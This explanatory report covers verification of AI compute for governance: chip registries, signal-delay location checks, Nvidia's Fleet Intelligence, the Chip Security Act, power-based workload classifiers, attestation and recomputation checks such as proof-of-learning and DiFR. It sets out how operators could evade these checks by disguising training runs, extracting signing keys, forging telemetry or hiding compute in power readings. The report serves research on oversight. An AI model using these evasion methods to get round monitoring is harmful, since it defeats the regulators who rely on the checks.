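Sales and customs records are the simplest place to start. A chip maker knows its first buyers, which are often server makers or cloud companies, and customs declarations show what crossed a border and its declared destination. Both kinds of record are kept for other purposes, but they may not show where chips go after a buyer resells them.

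A chip registry would continue the trail. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory, the owner would confirm where it was installed, and every later sale, move or disposal would need a new entry. Inspectors could then calculate

$$U = M - L - D$$

where $M$ is the number of chips made, $L$ the number whose location they have confirmed, $D$ the number they know to be destroyed and $U$ the number unaccounted for. A registry like this is still only a design. It would need proof of disposal as well as proof of purchase, because an owner could otherwise report a working chip as scrap.

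The chips already sold are the biggest gap in the count. Epoch hasn't traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to any owner. A new registry would depend on owners declaring the chips they already have. Even if they declared 99% of the world's chips, about 200,000 would be missing from the registry, as many as Colossus had in March 2025. The missing chips would matter much less if they were broken or scattered among thousands of small users than if one government held them, but the registry couldn't show which.

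Smuggling makes the gap harder to measure, because records list a smuggled chip under its last lawful owner until somebody checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. At about $30,000 a chip, a billion dollars would buy about 33,000. In an earlier case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had sent chips through Thailand and Malaysia. Nvidia says the diversion found so far is insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Prosecutions alone can't establish how many chips are smuggled, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

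If every new chip were registered at the factory, the unregistered share would shrink as old chips failed and faster ones replaced them. That would take years, and better algorithms would meanwhile let the remaining old chips train more capable models. A treaty might also have to let governments declare smuggled chips without a penalty, because otherwise governments would have a strong reason to leave those chips out of their declarations.

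### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry records where an owner says a chip is. A location check tests that claim remotely, using the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from a holder of that key, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. If the round trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be at most

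$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, because signals can't travel faster than light. It is probably within 400 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the verifier can conclude that the chip isn't there or in mainland China.

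A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away. A circle of that radius takes in much of China, but the chip may still be in Singapore. Cables take indirect routes, busy networks delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so they can't make a distant chip seem close. The verifier can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, or use several landmarks and find where their circles overlap.

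Even a good result only narrows a chip's location to a region. It can show that the chip hasn't moved to a distant country, but it usually can't distinguish the declared building from one across town or just over a nearby border. A chip with no network connection can't reply at all, and a missing reply may mean smuggling or a broken server. A rule based on these checks would therefore have to specify how often a chip must reply and what happens when it doesn't.

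A more serious problem is that the delay only limits the distance to whatever device holds the private key. If someone extracted the key from a chip, another device could answer in its place. According to MIRI, current chips don't have protection designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The method is therefore more useful against commercial smugglers than against a state with its own chip laboratories.

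### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which shows customers the condition and location of their chips. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can only read data, and its code is public so that customers can see what it collects.

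The software can also check a chip's identity by attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself and its configuration. This works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so the software can't use it to check many of the chips already sold.

Fleet Intelligence is optional for most customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counts worldwide.

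It is unclear how well the location check would work against a dishonest operator. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses server data and communication delays, but Nvidia's technical description doesn't mention delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties. Since the operator installs the program, a missing report should at least prompt a visit.

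Operators routinely use Fleet Intelligence to manage data centres, so it counts as deployed for another purpose. The new requirement could bring it closer to use in governance, although it would help to enforce an export control rather than a limit on training.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act aims to stop buyers abroad from diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The original version, published by Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips the bill covered. Later drafts gave the department more time and discretion.

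Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. It need not be a signal from the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already listed several options:

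- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips;
- location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the department approves.

These options differ greatly in strength. A certificate is only as reliable as the company that signs it, whereas a landmark check gives the department its own evidence. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The department could fix this in its detailed rules. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

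The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it. Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it harder to argue that no form of tracking is feasible but doesn't show that tracking would withstand tampering.

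The bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

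Even if it passes, the Act would create only a partial chip registry. Under the committee's wording, it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's AI training takes place, and it seems to leave out chips already abroad that don't change hands. It also wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip, a separate idea that Nvidia opposes.

### Inspecting a site

An inspector inside the building can check the other estimates directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. These visits would need no new technology, and MIRI compares them to the inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is political, because the inspected country has to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

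Inspectors would begin with the operator's list of servers and serial numbers. They wouldn't have to open every machine. If a share $f$ of the servers on the list is missing or fake, and inspectors check $n$ servers at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^{n}$$

A site with 200,000 chips has 25,000 eight-chip servers. If 1% of them were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and reach the servers before anyone could move equipment between rooms. They could confirm that a server's contents matched its label by opening it, obtaining signed proof of identity from its chips or running a short speed test.

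Checking a sample from the list can't reveal chips that the operator left off it. To find those, inspectors need to see every room and compare the count with the electricity supply. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s but the site's computing equipment draws 30 megawatts, that is 3 kilowatts per chip, about twice the normal figure, and the operator would have to explain the excess.

Between inspections, seals can show whether anyone has opened a rack or a door, and cameras can record what passes through the exits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used both at nuclear sites. In AI data centres, they would have to allow for technicians regularly replacing failed parts. Each replacement would break a seal, and inspectors would have to match the broken seal with a repair record, the serial number of the new part and the return or destruction of the old one.

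## Telling training from other work by power, network and usage records

A count of a site's chips shows how much training the site could do, but the chips may instead be serving a chatbot or simulating the weather. To find out what they are doing, a regulator can start with records that cloud companies already keep and then look at how the chips behave while they work.

### Records that cloud providers already keep

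A cloud provider rents out chips by the hour, so it has to know which customer used which chips and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, lists the data that providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP address | Yes | Often |
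| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No, to protect customers' secrets | Not applicable |

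Billing records alone are enough for a simple alarm. Ansari describes a scheme in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 40% utilisation, the 290,000 H100 chip-days needed to reach the EU threshold are just under 7 million chip-hours. A warning at a quarter of that would come after 1.7 million chip-hours, which a customer with 10,000 H100s would use in about a week. Warning this early leaves a margin for error in the utilisation figure, since even at full 16-bit speed the run would take 2.8 million chip-hours.

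A customer's total is only an upper limit on its training with that provider. A company that served a chatbot on those 10,000 chips would trigger the same warning after a week, so the warning is a reason to ask what the chips were doing, not proof of training. A customer who rents from several providers may stay below the warning level at each of them and go unnoticed unless a regulator adds up the totals. Cloud providers also have no records for chips that a developer runs on its own premises.

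Adding up usage across accounts and companies requires knowing who is behind each account. Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, would require a provider to confirm the customer's legal identity, find out who ultimately owns or controls it, and ask what it wants the chips for. Because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests checking those customers as thoroughly as banks check their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The checks would also help investigators trace the developer of a model after an accident, but they can't show what the customer is running.

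### How training differs from other work

Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from signals such as power draw and network traffic. The most distinctive signal from a large training run is a regular swing in power. The chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange gradients, in a cycle of about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a model in which calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

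Chips in a training run work in lockstep, so the power draw of $N$ chips swings $N$ times as much as that of one chip. Chips that serve separate users speed up and slow down at different moments, so their fluctuations partly cancel out and the total swing grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 chips, the swing is 10,000 times that of one chip for training and 100 times for independent inference.

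Network traffic follows the same cycle, with regular bulk exchanges between servers, but little of it leaves the site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a training run's external traffic as modest and intermittent, mostly downloads of data and software and uploads of checkpoints, so an outsider who monitored only the internet connection would learn little.

Training also uses memory differently from inference, because the chips have to store gradients and usually the optimiser's working values as well as the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by a single chip and found that the clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update of the parameters. This step, which inference doesn't have, causes a brief dip in power because the chip is mostly moving numbers to and from memory.

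A regulator could also use the mix of instructions a chip runs to separate AI from scientific computing. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that suggests measuring what share of the instructions multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since AI consists largely of such steps. This is less helpful for separating training from inference, because both consist of the same multiplications. Collecting detailed instruction counts also slows jobs down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one system that collects them using an Nvidia debugging tool makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

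None of these signs is unique to training. Prefill (processing the user's input) can keep a chip as busy as training does, and some non-AI programs also repeat the same cycle of calculations. A classifier therefore has to combine several signs.

### The MIT Supercloud result and its limits

Ansari reports that software can recognise training with 95% accuracy, citing *Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim and colleagues. The figure comes from classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. But Heim and colleagues claim only that the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures, not that they separated training from inference.

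The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, using more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud has. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

More importantly, nobody in the test was trying to hide anything. A classifier uses whatever features separate its examples, such as steady high utilisation. Some of those features only reflect how developers usually run their jobs, and an operator who wanted to mislead a regulator could change them.

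Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already provide can distinguish training from other work. They collected nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their first classifier, trained only on undisguised jobs, was 97.6% accurate on other undisguised jobs. When the researchers first disguised training as other work, the classifier detected some of the disguises only 6% of the time, and it missed some of the next set completely.

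They then retrained the classifier on the disguised jobs, designed new disguises and repeated the process for five rounds, after which the classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. They also left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data, to simulate an operator using a new kind of disguise. Average accuracy on the missing family was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. For the hardest disguises, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

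The retrained classifiers detected every disguise in their training data. The result depends heavily on whether the regulator or the operator adapted last, and a regulator can't know whether an operator has found a disguise that is missing from that data.

Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier detected it at least 99.6% of the time, even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways. This is encouraging because training frontier models takes thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

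The classifier also wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. If that rate applies to each half-minute of readings, a single chip would produce three or four false alarms an hour, and a site with 10,000 chips about 37,000. A regulator would have to wait for a pattern across many chips or over a longer period before acting.

### Sensors outside the chip

All of Rahman and Tajdari's readings reach the regulator through software that the data centre's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy for models that weren't in its training data.

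They also tested four disguises, each of which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one. It still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, but it detected the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimiser's update raised this to at least 98%.

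Those figures may not hold in another laboratory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied the two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings from the same model of chip. The classifier trained with examples of disguises labelled all of his ordinary prefill as training. The one trained without them wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. Kimpson's measuring equipment was set up differently, and his model was very small, with 168 million parameters. A regulator's equipment and a provider's models would vary too.

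Kimpson therefore tested a different approach, which MIRI researchers had suggested. The verifier records a chip's current while it does permitted work, fits a statistical model to those recordings, and raises an alarm when later readings don't fit the model. This requires no examples of training. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden within a day's recordings of inference, typically within three seconds. But Kimpson didn't test disguises adapted to this detector, which a determined operator would use.

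In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the chip was idle for all but about half an hour, when it ran inference. The monitor raised one false alarm while the chip was idle and none during inference, but the inference test was so short that the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

The method depends on good reference recordings. If they leave out some kind of permitted work, the verifier will notice, because the alarm will sound almost constantly whenever the chip does that work. But if the operator manages to include training in them, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known training, chosen to resemble what an operator might hide. Recording a single session isn't enough either. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference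 from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since scientific computing also triggered it. A provider that serves hundreds of models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did.

### One meter for a whole site

Fitting and protecting a probe on every chip would be hard at a site with 100,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether one meter on the electricity supply could detect the regular swings in power use that training produces. Its software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power swings at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next.

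The software allows for gradual change because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. With moderate drift, it detected every run, while the better of two simpler tests, which looked for a fixed frequency, detected 23%. Overall, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to a third. The hourly totals on an electricity bill would be useless here, so a regulator would have to install its own meter or get much more detailed data from the operator.

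A 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at a site doing no large-scale training. The researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% a day by combining a whole day's windows. They could still detect 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they found, which varies the amount of work between updates. In a small test on real hardware, training with that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

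All the detection figures come from simulated power data, since companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. The researchers took their model of training from published work but had to build the model of inference themselves. At a real site, batteries that smooth the power supply could hide the rhythm of training, and an operator might install them just to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. The software may also flag bulk inference that runs in a regular cycle, or fine-tuning that the rules allow.

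### Why power can't measure the amount of compute

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much took place. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy fundamentally limits evasion, because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a verifier who sees only the electricity supply doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation could remain hidden. They divide the energy $E$ that a machine uses over a period into three parts:

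$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ the average energy per operation for each, and $E_0$ the energy spent on everything else, such as cooling. The meter gives only $E$. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. The same reading can therefore fit very different amounts of hidden work.

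Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, a verifier using the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because capacity refers to the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one.) This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but the researchers found that at least 41% could be hidden in practice. The limit fell to 5.9% if the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

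At full 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could do $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 30 days. If the same percentages applied, 41% of that would be $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to exceed the EU threshold. With a limit of 5.9%, the hidden amount would be at most $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A power meter is therefore a reasonable way to notice suspicious work but a poor way to check a declared number of FLOP.

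### Counting operations on the chip

The chip could instead count its own operations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other chips. Engineers use them to find faults and speed up programs. The designers didn't build the counters to resist tampering, because a chip's owner normally has no reason to deceive itself. Software can read them through ordinary firmware, the low-level programs that control the chip, and an operator with full control of that software could report invented figures or replay old ones.

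Rahman and Tajdari list what would make the readings trustworthy:

- a protected path from the counter to the monitoring program, so that the operator can't alter the figures on the way;
- a signature on each reading from a key held in the hardware, with a safeguard against sending an old reading twice;
- a check when the system starts that the monitoring program is the approved version.

Even then, the verifier would have to combine the counts from every chip used in a run, and a total for each chip wouldn't distinguish training from inference. The verifier would still have to classify the work in some way, but could use figures that the operator couldn't easily forge.

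Ansari compares several designs for a meter. The cheapest would protect the counters that chips already have, but he considers it the weakest against a determined opponent. A second would scatter about 10,000 small metering circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, using about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors in total. Each circuit would be exposed on the chip's surface, but an attacker would have to defeat many of them. A third would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would check all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but defeating it would defeat the whole meter. Nobody has published figures for how much this design would slow the chip down.

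On-chip metering is still only a design. Ansari cites one estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips had it.

### Open telemetry from public clusters

One proposal is to start with the readings that chips already provide, despite their weaknesses. Publicly funded computing clusters would publish these readings in a shared archive, labelled with the job that each chip was running. The Swiss cluster Alps is a natural first candidate. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and researchers used it to train the open model Apertus. Frontier companies, which have larger clusters, are unlikely to publish labelled data, and independent researchers can't afford to produce it from runs of that size. Participants could later add power meters, network monitors and signed readings.

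Such an archive would fill the largest gap in the evidence. The studies of classifiers on real hardware used one to eight chips at a time, and the study of a whole facility used a simulation. Readings from thousands of chips would show whether the one-second rhythm is as clear in practice as in the simulation, and how often a classifier raises false alarms on a shared cluster running its usual mix of jobs. Researchers could also test competing classifiers on the same data, which would reveal failures like the one Kimpson found before a regulator relied on the classifiers.

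It would establish much less about dishonest operators. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies and governments of most concern could stay out, and readings from an honest cluster can't show how hard it would be to forge readings elsewhere. The clusters could run disguised training to test the classifiers, but a dishonest operator could study the same public data to learn how to evade them. A public research cluster also does a different mix of work from a commercial site that mostly serves chatbots, so false-alarm rates measured there might not apply to the commercial site.

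There is also a political risk that a company could join, publish a few harmless readings and present them as proof that it accepts verification. The proposal still seems worthwhile as research, because it would need no new chips or treaty, and regulators will need realistic error rates whichever kind of sensor they eventually adopt.

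## Checking declared work by attestation and recomputation

Power and traffic readings can suggest that a site's chips are training a model, but they can't confirm a developer's account of which model it trained or for how long. A verifier can check that account by collecting signed statements from the chips about their software, or by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. Neither method finds work the developer left out of its account, so the more ambitious designs also include monitoring of the site's cables and memory.

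### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The check has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
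2. As the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it together with the measurements.
4. The verifier uses the certificate to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compares the measurements with the maker's list of approved versions.

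The measurements a GPU signs cover only its own firmware and settings. The server's CPU starts the program that trains or runs the model, so the CPU has to measure the rest of the software and sign its own statement. Together, the two statements show only which software the server loaded, and the same software can often both train and run a model. To learn what the chips did, a regulator would have to require an approved program that records the work and signs the record.

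Nvidia offers attestation as part of *confidential computing*, which encrypts a customer's data so the server's owner can't read it. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with this feature, although Fleet Intelligence can't use attestation on that generation. Microsoft and Google rent out H100 servers with confidential computing. Nvidia says the Blackwell generation also protects data on the links between GPUs, and that Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole 72-chip rack. Customers use confidential computing to keep their data private, so it counts as deployed for another purpose.

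### Why a rival state may not trust the signature

A signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

Examining a chip is unlikely to show whether it can be trusted. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop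 trying to build trusted electronics for AI chips.

Attestation is also vulnerable to an operator with physical access to the machines. In October 2025 an academic team announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. The team could then undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs, because that protection depends on the processor in the same server. Chip makers generally don't promise to resist such attacks, since they assume the data centre is guarded. But in compute verification the party being checked usually controls the data centre, so attestation is much better suited to a regulator checking a mostly cooperative company than to rival states checking each other.

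### From saved snapshots to random re-runs

Recomputation depends less on the prover's chips than attestation does. The prover keeps a log of each training run, containing the code, the training data in the order the model processed it, the random seeds (the starting values from which software generates its random numbers) and regular snapshots of the model's parameters. The part of the run between two consecutive snapshots is called a *segment*.

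The prover first commits to the log by giving the verifier a hash of every entry, so it can't change an entry afterwards without changing the hash. After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each one, a machine that both parties trust loads the snapshot from the start of the segment, repeats the training on the logged data and compares the result with the snapshot from the end. The prover never has to publish the log, but the trusted machine needs access to the chosen segments.

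The idea began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a developer could prove it had trained a model by producing snapshots saved during training, which a thief wouldn't have. Because re-running the training never reproduced the snapshots exactly, the verifier had to accept small differences, and other researchers soon found that a cheat could construct false records within that tolerance.

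Yonadav Shavit (2023) applied the idea to treaties in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* In his scheme, each chip would occasionally save a hash of the parameters held in its memory. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run each one came from. A hash that matched no declared run would reveal unlogged training. The scheme would need firmware that the chip's owner couldn't alter, so inspectors would again have to trust the chip.

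Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then introduced *proof-of-training-data* in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They added two safeguards to the log. The developer must commit to its random seed in advance, so it can't try many seeds and pick one that gives a convenient result. The verifier also tests each snapshot on the data the model supposedly processed just before it. A model does slightly better on text it has recently trained on, and the effect fades as training continues, so a snapshot without the effect probably came from different data. In experiments on small models such as GPT-2, the safeguards caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning.

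Some current research tries to make re-runs match more closely, so that the verifier can set a tighter tolerance for differences. The rest replaces Shavit's on-chip record with devices outside the chip.

### How many segments to check

The formula for checking servers against an operator's list also works for a log. If a share $f$ of the segments is false, and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

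$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^{k}$$

To have a 95% chance when 1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 checks in practice. The number is the same whether the log has a hundred thousand segments or a billion. A table in Cankaya's overview shows how the result changes with the number of checks:

| Segments checked, all correct | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of detecting a false share of 1% | Chance of detecting a false share of 0.1% |
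|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | almost 100% | 95.0% |

At a big site, even 1% can be a lot of compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a year, and 1% of that is $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, more than the EU threshold. With 2,995 checks the verifier could lower the limit to 0.1%, or $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is still slightly above the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

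The formula is only valid under several assumptions:

- The log covers all the work. If the prover leaves a training run out of the log, no amount of sampling from the log will find it.
- The prover commits to the log before it learns which segments the verifier will check, and it can't predict the choice.
- All segments involve about the same amount of compute. Otherwise the verifier should choose larger segments more often, since a prover could put its false entries in a few very large ones.
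- A re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299.
- Honest segments always pass. If the check wrongly fails 1% of them, a completely honest log has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 299 checks.

The first assumption is the most important, because a prover who wants to hide a training run has little reason to log it.

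The compute needed for checking depends on the size of a segment. With hourly snapshots, a 29-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would have about 700 segments. If 1% of them were false, the verifier would have to repeat roughly 240, a third of the whole run, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Splitting the same run into a million segments would raise the number of checks to 299, because the sample would no longer be a large part of the log, but those checks would take only $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or two weeks on 64 H100s. However, a full snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters takes up around ten terabytes, and a million of them would be very expensive to store.

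Inference takes much less compute to check because it consists of many short, separate jobs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, less than three hours' work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. If 0.1% of requests were falsely declared, that sample would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

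### Why identical jobs give slightly different numbers

Chips store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

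A GPU splits each large sum among many small circuits and then combines their results. The order of the additions depends on the chip model, the software version and the *batch size*, the number of requests the chip processes together. A busy server changes its batch size constantly, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in software that converts text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the values by at most about $10^{-7}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-4}$ with 16-bit numbers. With one 8-bit method, the other inputs in the batch could change the result by up to 0.03.

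Such small differences can still change a model's answer. When two next tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and all the text after it may be different. In one test, researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always select the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. A verifier who checked work only by generating the text again and comparing it would accuse many honest provers.

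### How DiFR separates noise from false records

*DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference" (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), presents a check that tolerates rounding noise but leaves little room for a false record. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how language models choose tokens. The model scores each possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly.

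The verifier doesn't generate a new answer. It feeds the prover's whole text through a trusted copy of the model, which is usually three to five times as fast as generating it. At each position the verifier calculates

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{c} + T g_{c})$$

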